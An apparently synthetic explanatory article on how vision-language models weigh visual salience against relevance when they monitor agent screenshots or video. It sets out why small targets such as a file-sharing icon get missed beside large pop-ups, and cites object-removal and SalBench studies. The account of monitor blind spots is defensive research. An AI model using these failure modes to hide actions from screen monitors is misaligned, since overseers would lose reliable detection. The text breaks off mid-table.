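# Visual salience and relevance in AI models that monitor screens and video

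## Salience, relevance and how a vision-language model reads an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. The current general-purpose models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all work this way. A VLM can serve as a monitor, which receives images along with a rule or a question and decides whether to raise an alarm. It can check screenshots from a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software through the screen by clicking, typing and scrolling, or footage from a camera in a warehouse or on a road.

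For example, a monitor might be instructed to raise an alarm when an agent exposes private data. It receives a screenshot, 1920 by 1080 pixels, of the agent working in a company's file-storage program. A brightly coloured promotional pop-up in the middle, 960 by 540 pixels, covers a quarter of the screen. Off to one side, next to the name of a file of customer records, an icon of 24 by 24 pixels shows that the file is now open to anyone on the internet.

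The pop-up has high salience, which is how strongly something stands out by its appearance alone, through size, central position, contrast, colour or motion. The icon has very little salience, but it has relevance, which is how much something matters to the question or the rule in force, whatever it looks like. The icon is therefore the target, which the monitor should report. The pop-up is a distractor, an irrelevant item that may draw the monitor's response.

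Failing to report the icon is a miss, and raising an alarm on a screen with no target is a false alarm. Recall is the share of real targets that the monitor reports, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Suppose ten of a hundred screenshots show an exposed file, and the monitor raises eight alarms, six of them correct. Its recall is then 60% and its precision 75%.

Salience bias means giving a thing more weight than its relevance warrants because it is salient. It includes size bias, which comes from an object's area, and centre bias, which comes from its closeness to the middle of the image. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, measured both and found that they are stronger in VLMs than in people. Missing the icon is not enough to show that a monitor has a salience bias, because it may have missed the icon for reasons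 unrelated to the pop-up.

### Contrast, goals and meaning in human vision

The term "salience" comes from research on human attention, where it has a narrower meaning. In *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), 21 researchers from rival theoretical camps agreed on a glossary for the study of visual distraction, which defines salience as local feature contrast. A red bar is salient among green bars but not among other red bars, so salience depends on an item's surroundings. It also comes in degrees. Central position plays no part in this definition, but size can when one item is much larger than its neighbours. The experiments in *Size Matters* indicate that a large item can draw people's attention in a search task even when its size is irrelevant. Tests of VLMs tend to examine size, position and contrast side by side, so the wider sense of the word is more useful for them.

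Attentional capture, in the same glossary, is an involuntary shift of attention towards something other than the target. Goal-directed attention is the intentional favouring of places or features that matter to the task. Many theories combine the two in a priority map, a representation of the visual field in which every location has a level of activation and attention goes, roughly, to the peak. The map draws on salience, the observer's goals, past experience with similar displays, and knowledge of scenes (a person looking for a toaster starts near the kitchen counter). On this account, nothing has an intrinsic power to capture attention, and a sudden flash can have lower priority than a duller item in the colour the observer is looking for. Liesefeld and colleagues also point out that a distractor can impair performance without capturing attention, because filtering it out may delay the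 response to the target.

Researchers still disagree about how much people's goals can limit the effect of salience on attention. *The Attentional Capture Debate* illustrates the dispute with a police car's flashing lights, which people might look at either because they want to or because the lights pull their attention automatically. In *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*, Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025) say that when people can resist such capture is still an open question.

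Those studies mostly use simple displays of coloured shapes. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of real scenes, and distinguishes attention "pulled" by image contrast from attention "pushed" by meaning and goals. The researchers cut each photograph into overlapping circular patches, had large numbers of online workers rate how meaningful each patch was on its own, and averaged the ratings into a "meaning map". They then compared this map, and a conventional map of image salience, with where viewers' eyes had rested. Both maps predicted the eye movements, but they also correlated strongly with each other. Once the researchers controlled for that correlation, only meaning still helped explain where people looked. This was true even when viewers had to count bright patches, a task in which meaning was no help. Critics have objected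 that the maps do not really measure meaning. *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) rejects that objection.

Whoever is right about the maps, the correlation can mislead anyone who tests a VLM. In ordinary photographs, the things that stand out are often also the things that matter, so a model that describes them may be following either property. The screenshot with the pop-up is useful because what stands out in it is not what matters, so the model's description can help show which property it is following.

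### Relevance to what?

Relevance depends on a purpose, so it can't be estimated from the pixels alone, as salience can. The philosopher Paul Grice made this point about conversation in 1975, when he proposed that cooperative speakers follow maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner. *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) summarises the maxim of relation as requiring an utterance to be relevant to the ongoing discourse. If the question about the screenshot were "Which advertisements did the agent encounter?", the pop-up would be the target and the sharing icon would not matter, even though the image was the same.

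Ma and colleagues asked VLMs to describe one object in a photograph so that another person could pick it out. One model, describing a small sandwich, added that it was a traditional food in Western countries, which doesn't help anyone find it. On a measure of irrelevant content, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90% with the plain instruction and 53% when also told to be brief. People's spoken descriptions scored 9%. Whether a model has said too much, as here, or too little, as when it misses something, depends on what the answer is for.

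A monitor's purpose comes from a written instruction, and written instructions are incomplete. Suppose the operator asks only whether the agent submitted a form. A monitor that answers "yes" without mentioning the exposed file has respected the maxim of relation if only the form matters, but it has failed if the operator wanted to know whether anything had gone wrong and asked about the form because it was the obvious thing to check. Whether an omission counts as a miss depends on which rule the monitor is enforcing, so that rule has to be stated before the test.

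### From pixels to words

A small detail in a screenshot can be lost at more than one stage before the model answers. First, the software may shrink the image to fit the model's limits. It then divides the image into square patches. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. A connecting component converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, the units in which the language model takes in an image. The language model receives these along with the tokens of the written question and produces its answer one token at a time.

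*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for several open models. The models differ in how they turn patches into tokens, which matters for small objects. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied model from 2023, keeps one visual token for each patch. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL compress the patches into a fixed number of tokens, so a patch has no token of its own. In all of them, the encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the question, so rewording the question cannot recover a detail lost in shrinking or encoding.

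While it writes, the language model draws on the tokens through attention. This is a calculation, and it shares little more than a name with the human faculty. For each new token of the answer, the model computes a score *s* for every token in its input, visual and textual, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

*wᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

Tokens with larger weights contribute more to what comes next. The model repeats this calculation many times, in parallel and in successive layers. The scores depend on the question and on what the model learned in training.

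Under this formula, a large object has an advantage because it occupies more visual tokens. Suppose the pop-up occupies 81 tokens and the icon occupies one. If all the scores are equal, the pop-up receives 81 times as much total weight as the icon. For the icon to receive as much weight as the whole pop-up, its score must exceed the pop-up tokens' shared score by the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.4. Training can produce gaps of that size, and a good monitor needs them. Area alone therefore doesn't determine what the answer will mention, and experiments are needed to show whether trained models lean towards large objects.

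A model rarely takes in every frame of a video. By default, Google's Gemini models extract one frame per second, and Google's *Media resolution* guide lists a default of about 70 tokens per video frame for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, compared with 1,120 for a still image. At those settings, ten minutes of video comes to 600 frames and about 42,000 visual tokens. If the 70 tokens are spread evenly over a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each covers a square about 172 pixels on a side, and a 24-pixel icon takes up about 2% of that square. Google recommends 280 tokens per frame, four times the default, when small details or dense text matter.

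Sampling can also skip an event. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, concede that sampling at one frame per second can easily miss split-second changes. The mode they introduce lets the model search the recording and load only the stretches that the prompt seems to call for, at a higher frame rate if necessary. The model therefore judges relevance before it has encoded most of the frames. This should help with events that the prompt describes, but the model may never load the stretch containing an event that the prompt doesn't mention.

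### The screenshot in numbers

An older model such as LLaVA-1.5 accepts images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The screenshot shrinks to 336 by 189 pixels, or 17.5% of its original width. The icon shrinks from 24 pixels wide to 4.2 and covers about 18 square pixels, or 9% of one patch. At that size it can hardly show a padlock, let alone whether the padlock is open or closed. The pop-up measures 168 by 94.5 pixels and covers the area of 81 patches.

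Current models accept much larger images. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards divide images into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and accept a 1920 by 1080 screenshot without resizing it, which uses 2,691 visual tokens. The icon therefore stays 24 pixels wide. Other Claude models shrink the screenshot to 1456 by 819, which reduces the icon to about 18 pixels. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and by default keeps the 1920 by 1080 screenshot at full size. Its "low" setting fits the image into a square of 512 by 512 pixels.

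| Image handling | Screenshot as the model receives it | Width of icon | Icon as share of one patch | Patches filled by pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336-pixel input, 14-pixel patches | 336 × 189 | 4.2 px | 9% | 81 |
| Claude before version 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 18.2 px | 42% | 380 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 × 1080 | 24 px | 73% | 661 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1920 × 1080 | 24 px | 56% | 506 |
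| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 | 6.4 px | 4% | 36 |

The last row shows that the older models' problem now depends partly on settings. An operator who screens thousands of screenshots a day has a reason to choose the cheap option, which shrinks the icon to about six pixels again. OpenAI recommends the original size for small objects and for computer use. Larger screens also bring the shrinking back. Claude's newer models reduce a 3840 by 2160 pixel screenshot to 2576 by 1449, so a 24-pixel icon comes out at 16. Sometimes the operator's own code does the shrinking, because Anthropic's computer-use tool rejects oversized screenshots and the developer has to reduce them before sending, according to the company's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide. A test report therefore needs to give the size of the image as well as the name of the model.

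Resizing an image multiplies the areas of the pop-up and the icon by the same factor, so the pop-up has 900 times the icon's area in every row of the table. Counted in tokens, the imbalance can grow with resolution. In the smallest image, the icon often falls inside a single patch, while the pop-up covers 81. At full size on a recent Claude model, the icon usually overlaps four patches and the pop-up covers 661, a ratio of about 165 to one. A sharper image makes the icon legible to the model but also gives the pop-up more tokens. If the pop-up was drawing the answer away from the icon, a sharper image may not stop it.

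### Four explanations of a miss

Suppose now that the monitor reports nothing. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The monitor may have missed a legible icon because the pop-up was more salient. This explanation, salience competition, is the only one of the four that involves salience bias. If it is correct, the monitor should report the icon once the pop-up is gone and everything else stays the same size.

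If poor resolution is the cause instead, removing the pop-up will not help. An icon that has shrunk to four pixels needs a larger image or a crop. A legibility control checks that the model recognises the target in an enlarged crop. Passing this control rules out that the icon is unknown to the model, but it does not show that the icon was legible at its original size. Cropping also removes the pop-up as it enlarges the icon, so an improvement could come from either change. Telling the two explanations apart requires removing the pop-up without enlarging the icon and, in a separate test, enlarging the icon with the pop-up still in place.

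A narrow instruction can also cause a miss. A monitor told to confirm that the agent submitted a form may not mention the exposed file because nobody asked about it, much as people absorbed in a counting task can overlook an unexpected event in plain view. A reportability control tests for this by asking the model an open question about the same image. If the model then reports the file, the image was good enough and the pop-up didn't prevent detection, at least under that question, so the fault lies in how the operator framed the task.

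The last possibility is that the model reports what usually appears instead of what is on the screen. VLMs learn from enormous numbers of images in which familiar things mostly look the same. If the file list in this program nearly always shows a closed padlock, a model may report a closed padlock when the screen shows an open one. In that case, enlarging the image or removing the pop-up may not help. A good test would put the same icon, at the same size, into a layout for which the model has learned no usual pattern.

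More than one of these factors can contribute to a single miss. When an icon is blurred, the model relies more on what it expects to see. A narrow instruction lowers the scores of everything it does not mention, so those items are more likely to lose out to a bright pop-up. An experiment that changes only the size of the target, or only the wording of the question, can show that the factor matters without showing that it was the only cause.

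## Removing objects from scenes: what models and people treat as important

If a description of a photograph depends on one object, removing that object should change the description. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein used this idea to compare 19 VLMs with people, and their study is the most direct evidence so far that VLMs have a salience bias. The figures below come from the study's later version, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which corrects some errors in the first.

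### How the method works

The method began in research on eye movements, where the overlap between salience and relevance in ordinary photographs is also a problem. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2025) illustrates a way to separate the two with a picture of someone changing the batteries in a remote control. The most salient object is a sheet of blue paper. Removing the paper hardly affects how people describe the scene, but removing the remote control changes their descriptions a great deal.

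People did the photo editing, describing and comparing in that study, but Wen and colleagues automated most of this work. GPT-4o listed the objects in photographs of everyday scenes, leaving out background such as sky, walls and ground. A segmentation model, SAM 3, then traced the outline of each object. The researchers merged neighbouring outlines that had the same label, so that candles arranged in a heart counted as one object, and discarded any outline covering more than 30% of the image. An image generator, Nano Banana 2, removed one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background. Two people checked each edited image, and the researchers discarded those where the object remained. This left 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions, with three to six versions per scene.

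Models and people then received the same instruction to describe each image by guessing in one sentence what might be happening, leaving out objects that do not help explain it. None of the 227 human participants saw two versions of the same scene. The researchers discarded 62 poor responses, which left 16,603 descriptions, about ten per image. Each model described each image five times because its wording varies between runs.

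To compare descriptions, an embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The counterfactual semantic saliency (CSS) of an object *o* is one minus the average similarity between descriptions with the object and descriptions without it:

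CSS(*o*) = 1 − (1/*N*²) Σⱼ Σₖ cos(*e*(*dⱼ*), *e*(*d′ₖ*))

Here *dⱼ* is a description of the original image, *d′ₖ* is a description of the edited image, *e* is the embedding, and *N* is the number of descriptions per image, which is five for the models.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a photograph shows a woman mending a puncture, with a small pump in her hand and a large van parked behind her. If each version has only two human descriptions, there are four pairs to compare.

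CSS(pump) = 1 − (0.74 + 0.70 + 0.68 + 0.72)/4 = 0.29

CSS(van) = 1 − (0.95 + 0.93 + 0.94 + 0.90)/4 = 0.07

For people, the pump is more important than the van. A model that scored the pump 0.12 and the van 0.20 would reverse the human order. Two people rarely describe the same picture in the same words, so even an unedited photograph compared with itself would score a little above zero, and the van's human score of 0.07 may reflect only such differences in wording. The order of the scores within a scene is therefore more informative than their size.

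The method depends on the embeddings tracking meaning as people judge it. Murlidaran and Eckstein found that similarity scores from two embedding models correlated with human ratings at 0.70 and 0.72, about as well as human raters correlated with each other (0.75). Wen and colleagues used a different embedding model, but its scores correlated at about 0.95 with those from two others they tried.

### How far models and people agree

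To measure agreement among people, the researchers split the ten people who had described each edited image into two groups of five. The two groups had the same most important object in 73% of scenes. The models matched the first group in 57% to 65% of scenes. An object picked at random would match in about 25% of scenes, given the number of objects in each.

They also compared whole rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of object pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.58 between the two groups of people and between 0.37 and 0.51 when a model was compared with a human group. Leaving ties aside, the two human groups agreed on the order of about 79% of pairs, while a model and a human group agreed on 69% to 76%.

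The figures for human agreement may be slightly high because both groups seem to share the same ten descriptions of the original photograph. Anything odd in those descriptions would push both sets of scores in the same direction, so two entirely separate groups might agree a little less often.

The gap between models and people also varies with how clear the human answer is. Wen and colleagues sorted the scenes into quarters by how reliably one person's description of each version would pick out the same object as everyone's descriptions combined. In the least certain quarter, the models did no worse than people. In the second most certain quarter, the models matched the human answer 74% of the time on average, compared with 99% for people. In the most certain quarter, the figures were 92% and 100%. The human scores are near-perfect partly because of the sorting, since the same responses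 determine both how certain a scene is and how well people agree on it.

The gap remained when a different kind of image generator, MAT, made all the edits, and also with the other two embedding models. Generators sometimes alter parts of an image that they should leave alone, but these changes had little connection with the size of the removed object and affected people and models in similar ways. However, the open models agreed with people significantly less when they gave a single, deterministic description of each image. A monitor that answers once per image would not benefit from averaging over five attempts.

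The models can still describe scenes well. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) found that recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 described film scenes with complicated social interactions about as well as the highest-ranked human participants. They rarely overlooked or misidentified relevant objects. The only kind of error that remained noticeable was relying on different parts of the image than people did. The study detected this by covering a third of the image at a time and comparing the effects on human and model descriptions. This test is coarse because the cover had only three positions, and images that failed it often still had good descriptions. A model can evidently describe an intact scene much as a person would while depending on different things in it.

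### Size, position, contrast and people

Wen and colleagues next asked which kinds of object had too much or too little influence. They measured an object's size by the area of its outline and its centrality by its distance from the middle of the image. They measured low-level salience as the highest value inside the outline on a map of local contrast in brightness, colour and orientation. They recorded whether the object was a person, and correlated each attribute with the CSS scores across all 1,306 edited images.

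Human scores were related to all four attributes, as expected, since photographers tend to make the subject of a picture large and central. A model is therefore biased only where its correlation differs from the human one. By this measure, the models were too sensitive to size, centrality and contrast, and not sensitive enough to people. The contrast finding is the least certain, because fewer models differed significantly from humans under one of the alternative embeddings. The three visual attributes also overlap. A larger outline is more likely to include a high-contrast spot, so some of the apparent sensitivity to contrast may be sensitivity to size.

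Noise in the human scores can't explain the whole difference between people and models. Human scores combine the words of many individuals, while each model's scores come from repeated runs of one system, whose descriptions probably vary less. Noisier scores produce weaker correlations, so people could appear less influenced by size than they are. But noise would also weaken the human correlation with the presence of a person, and that correlation was stronger than the models'.

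Eye-movement research has established that viewers look at faces and human figures whatever their task. Murlidaran and Eckstein connect this habit with understanding a scene. They staged 36 scenes, each with at least one person, and removed people and hands as well as objects. In 28 of the scenes, removing the people changed the descriptions most. In another test, participants saw each scene for half a second while keeping their eyes on an object that was either critical or irrelevant to it. Those looking at the critical object described the scene more accurately.

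It is unclear why the models respond less to people. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may mention people less often than human viewers do, or may describe people who are no longer in the picture. If a monitor watches a warehouse for anyone standing near a moving forklift, the first problem would cause it to miss people and the second would cause false alarms. Counting how often descriptions mention a person before and after the edit would help to decide between the two explanations. The researchers suspect that the models are too sensitive to size and position because their training images have large, centred subjects and captions that concentrate on those subjects, but they did not test this.

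### The fishing rod

In one photograph, the most important object for people was a fishing rod. When it was removed, their descriptions changed from fishing equipment to something more like a pile of rubbish. None of the 19 models ranked the rod first, which Wen and colleagues attribute to a white bird that takes up much more of the picture.

Another explanation they offer is that models can often infer a missing object from its surroundings, and sometimes describe it as if it were still there. If a model still wrote about fishing after the rod was removed, the rod would get a low score even if the model had noticed it in the original. CSS can't distinguish between ignoring the rod, inferring it and hallucinating it. The difference matters to a monitor's operator, who would want sound inferences but not reports of things that are absent. If small objects are generally easier to infer than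 large ones, inference alone could also make models look size-biased across the whole dataset.

A low score may also mean that the object was too small for the model to make out. Even if the model could make out the rod, the rod's score does not show that the bird drew the description away from it. If the bird and the rod compete for salience, the rod should matter more to the description once the bird is gone. Testing this requires two more edited versions of the scene, one without the bird and one without either object.

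In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) discuss other weaknesses of removing one object at a time. A scene with a cake, candles and paper hats still looks like a birthday party after the cake is removed. Each object gets a low score because the others convey the same information, even though together they determine what the scene means. Removing an object can also make the scene strange. If a table is removed from under its bottles and plates, people may describe floating crockery, and the table will seem far more important than it was.

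### Does size bias explain the gap?

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein call size the main reason for the gap between models and people. For each of 19 models, they calculated the difference between the model's sensitivity to an attribute and people's. They then correlated this difference with the gap in accuracy at picking the most important object. A negative correlation for size means that the models whose sensitivity to size most exceeded people's tended to agree with people least.

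| Attribute | Correlation with accuracy gap | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.61 | 0.021 |
| Low-level salience | −0.37 | 0.127 |
| Centrality | −0.23 | 0.264 |
| Person or not | −0.15 | 0.340 |

In the first version of the paper, the text omitted the minus sign from the correlation for size, and the table swapped the correlations for low-level salience and for people. The p-values were correct.

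A correlation of −0.61 would account for about 38% of the variation among the models. But there are only 19 models, and they are not independent. They belong to six families (Claude, Gemini, Gemma, GPT-5.4, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL), whose members probably share training data and design. When the researchers shuffled the size measurements among the objects, chance correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what about 11 independent models would produce. For 19 independent models, it would be about 0.24. With 11 models, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.89 to −0.02.

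The p-value also comes from one of four tests. Multiplying it by four, the simplest correction, gives 0.084, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between −0.61 for size and −0.37 for low-level salience could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of the attributes is uncertain.

Even a firm correlation would not show that size bias causes models to disagree with people. Weaker models might be more influenced by size and also agree less with people for unrelated reasons. The models' excess sensitivity to size is well supported, and it plausibly contributes to the gap. Showing that it is the main cause would require an experiment that changes an object's size while keeping its meaning and surroundings the same.

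### Attention maps and salience maps

Instead of removing objects, one can look inside the model to see which parts of the image receive the most attention. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein tried this with an open model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. They mapped the image using raw attention weights, Grad-CAM (which uses gradients to estimate which regions influenced the output), and a method that combines the two. Each method produced a separate map for each word of a description, so they merged the maps by keeping the highest value at each location. They then scored each object by the highest value inside its outline.

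The resulting rankings were negatively correlated with the CSS rankings, with a Kendall's tau of −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for the combined method. Maps unrelated to object importance would give a tau near zero, so the negative values suggest that the peaks tended to fall on less important objects. Because the researchers took maximum values twice, a single stray peak could decide an object's score, and another way of combining the maps might do better. They also tested only one small model. Still, an operator should not treat a bright patch over the right part of a screenshot as evidence that the monitor's answer depended on what is there.

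Predicting importance from the image alone works better than this, but not as well as asking a VLM. The next table combines results from both papers on the same 307 scenes. Its salience maps include GBVS, which responds only to local contrast, and DeepGaze IIE, which was trained on recorded human eye movements.

| Source of the ranking | Picks the same most important object as people |
|---|---|
| Second group of people | 73% |
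| Best of the 19 VLMs | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, as tested by Wen, Skaza and colleagues | 63% |
| Ovis2, an open VLM | 58% |
| Weakest of the 19 VLMs | 57% |
| U²-Net, trained to outline prominent objects | 48% |
| DeepGaze IIE | 46% |
| GBVS | 39% |
| Random choice | 25% |

Wen, Skaza and colleagues also find the gap, with GPT-5.4 ten points below people, but they use the same scenes and human descriptions, so this is not an independent replication. They also compare VLMs with GBVS, which helps show how large the bias is. If VLMs simply described whatever had the most contrast, they would agree with people about as often as GBVS does, but they agree much more often.

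A second test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. It uses the 36 staged scenes, which form 18 pairs. The scenes in each pair look almost identical, but a small change, such as a different posture or a moved object, gives them different meanings. The median correlation between the maps for the two scenes was 0.90 for GBVS and 0.95 for DeepGaze, so those maps hardly changed when the meaning did. It was 0.50 for maps built from GPT-5.4's descriptions and 0.55 for those built from Ovis2's. Maps of where people looked had a correlation of 0.25. GPT-5.4 and Ovis2 therefore respond to what a scene means, although less than human gaze does, and their judgements mostly follow relevance, with some bias towards salience.

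### From describing a scene to enforcing a rule

All these comparisons use human consensus about what is happening in a picture as a proxy for relevance, but people's priorities change with the task. In Murlidaran and Eckstein's experiments, people's gaze pattern without instructions correlated at 0.54 with their pattern when describing the scene, but only at 0.42 with their pattern when counting objects and 0.32 when searching for one.

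A monitor's task is closer to searching than to describing a scene. If asked to say in one sentence what is happening in the screenshot of the file-storage program, most people would probably say that someone is managing company files. They would not mention a 24-pixel icon, and neither would a model that agreed with them perfectly. Agreement with people on open descriptions is therefore a poor target for a monitor. The excess sensitivity to size is still a warning that a model may favour large objects when its instructions leave room for judgement.

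The study also used photographs of scenes, which lack the dense text and small controls of a computer screen. The researchers excluded objects that covered more than 30% of an image, so the pop-up in the screenshot, at 25%, would only just qualify. The study therefore provides no evidence about dialogs that fill half the screen.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) also applied object removal to a model with a definite task: Alpamayo 1, which plans a car's path from camera images. They removed 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 street scenes and measured how far the planned path moved. An object's size correlated only weakly with its effect on the path (0.25). Removing a traffic light shifted the path by 0.48 metres on average, compared with 0.46 for a person and 0.35 for a car, although traffic lights take up little of the image. Where the researchers could tell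 the light's colour, red lights had about three times the effect of green ones.

Size was still related to influence, however. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential 13,932. This may be partly justified in traffic, since a nearby vehicle looks larger and is also more likely to get in the way. Judging whether the model gave size too much weight would require a separate measure of how much each object should matter to the driver.

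The rankings were also unstable. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank in all three runs. About 40% of the objects that ranked in the top three stayed there. The averages for traffic lights or cars are more reliable than the ranking in any one scene, so an operator who wants to know which object caused a monitor's error in a particular image would have to repeat the test many times.

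## Tests in which models miss what stands out to people

Several experiments have found that models miss things that stand out to people, even though the object-removal experiments suggest that VLMs let large and central objects influence their descriptions too much. Models overlook differences between similar items, and sometimes they report a regular pattern where the image contains an exception.

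### Naming the odd one out

People find some targets almost at once. A single red bar among green bars seems to "pop out", and adding more green bars hardly slows the search. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) explains that search takes more effort when the viewer has to combine features, for example to find the one bar that is both red and vertical.

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on simpler kinds of odd items. Its benchmark, SalBench, contains 2,514 synthetic images, each a grid of 49 items in which one differs from the rest in colour, orientation or size. It also contains 2,001 photographs of groups of similar objects. In these, the odd object may also differ in shape, focus, location or pattern, and it may differ in several ways at once.

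The model has to choose from the list the feature or features that set the odd object apart, but it never has to point to the object. In the detection task, it receives only the image and the list. The referring task adds the object's coordinates to the question, and the visual referring task adds a red box around the object in the image.

The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. For colour, precision is the share of the model's "colour" answers that are right, and recall is the share of images with a colour difference that the model labels "colour".

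F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 for each feature and averaged the results. The table gives scores for the detection task when prompts contained no worked examples. The models date from 2024.

| Model | Synthetic: overall | Colour | Orientation | Size | Photographs: overall | Colour | Orientation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 97.2 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 47.6 | 95.5 | 51.7 | 32.9 |
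| Qwen2-VL-72B | 88.8 | 97.2 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 41.7 | 93.7 | 23.7 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 94.6 | 83.4 | 82.0 | 48.2 | 95.2 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| Molmo-7B | 67.2 | 95.3 | 40.8 | 69.3 | 32.0 | 88.5 | 15.2 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 24.6 | 91.1 | 13.4 | 19.3 |

The paper's abstract says GPT-4o achieved "only 47.6% accuracy", but that number is its F1 score on the photographs. The best models did much better on the synthetic images, which are closer to the displays used in research on human attention.

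The colour scores for photographs are less impressive than they look. About 84% of the photographs contain a colour difference, so a model that answered "colour" every time would have a precision of 84%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 91%. LLaVA 1.6 scored 91.1% on colour in photographs and 0.1% on colour in the synthetic grids, where it seems to have answered "size" nearly every time. Dahou and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards colour, but some of them may only have tended to answer "colour" regardless of what the photograph showed.

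The low scores on the other features are also hard to interpret, because it is partly a matter of judgement whether an odd object in a photograph also differs in "pattern" or "location". People might see the object immediately and still choose different labels. The main paper gives no human scores.

Telling the models where to look made little difference on photographs, so failing to find the object was probably not their main problem. Claude's score rose from 48.2 to 51.1 with coordinates and 53.9 with a red box, while GPT-4o's fell from 47.6 to 47.3 with coordinates and 42.6 with the box. On the synthetic images, the red box reduced GPT-4o's overall score from 89.2 to 73.5 and its size score from 84.0 to 52.0. Three worked examples brought the overall score back up to 86.7, so the model could apparently see the differences but had trouble with the format. An operator who draws boxes on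 screenshots to guide a monitor should check that the boxes help.

Dahou and colleagues looked for the cause in the vision encoder. They compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of sentences saying that one object differs in colour, size or another feature, and checked which sentence matched best. On synthetic images, the best match was a correct sentence 41% to 55% of the time across the five encoders they tried, against 25% for random choice. On photographs, the encoders did worse than chance. But an encoder may capture a difference without placing the image close to an abstract sentence about it. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can be present in the encoder's output and still not reach the answer. For pictures of animals with an extra leg, a simple classifier reading the encoder's output got the leg count right 95%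 of the time, while the five commercial VLMs in the study answered correctly in 2% of cases.

### How large a difference the models need

Some odd items in the grids stand out far more than others. Dahou and colleagues sorted the synthetic images by how much the odd item differed from the rest and reported accuracy for the two best models.

| Feature | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
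| Colour | GPT-4o | 99.8% | 100% | 66.1% |
| Colour | Qwen2-VL-72B | 100% | 100% | 60.1% |
| Orientation | GPT-4o | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Orientation | Qwen2-VL-72B | 98.6% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| Size | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 59.1% | 36.8% |
| Size | Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.2% | 50.5% | 46.0% |

In the "easy" size tests, the target has more than three times the area of its neighbours, or less than 0.3 times. In the "hard" tests, the ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5, so some targets are almost the same size as the rest. Many people would struggle with those too, so the 36.8% is weak evidence that models miss the obvious. The medium level is more worrying, because GPT-4o got about four in ten wrong even though a larger target there is roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as wide as its neighbours, a difference most people would probably notice.

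The hard colour images have a similar problem. The researchers measured the distance between two colours by their red, green and blue values, and counted a distance of up to 50 as hard, out of a maximum of about 442. Without human results at each level, nobody can tell how much of the decline is specific to the models.

Orientation seems to be the exception, since both models stayed above 95% accuracy even when the target was rotated by less than 30 degrees. However, GPT-4o may have defaulted to "orientation" when it did not detect a difference. Its accuracy on orientation images was about 97%, but its F1 was only 86.3, which implies that more than a fifth of its "orientation" answers were wrong. Such a default would raise its accuracy on hard orientation images and lower it on hard size and colour images. Similarly, a monitoring model that defaults to "nothing unusual" in uncertain cases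 will look very accurate on ordinary screens.

GPT-4o's average F1 fell modestly as the number of distractors rose, from 47.0 on photographs with fewer than 7 to 41.6 on those with more than 25. Its colour score hardly changed, but its pattern score fell from 57.0 to 29.4 and its location score from 23.6 to 4.8. These results are hard to compare with pop-out in people because human studies usually measure response time, and because objects in crowded photographs tend to be smaller.

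### Scores for newer models

More recent models do better. *See Further, Think Deeper* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new test built from 409 synthetic images and 252 photographs in SalBench. The model has to name the odd feature and draw a box around the odd object. The researchers scored the boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect box scores 100%, and a box that doesn't overlap the correct one scores zero.

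| Model | F1 for naming the feature | IoU for locating the object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.9 | 7.9% |
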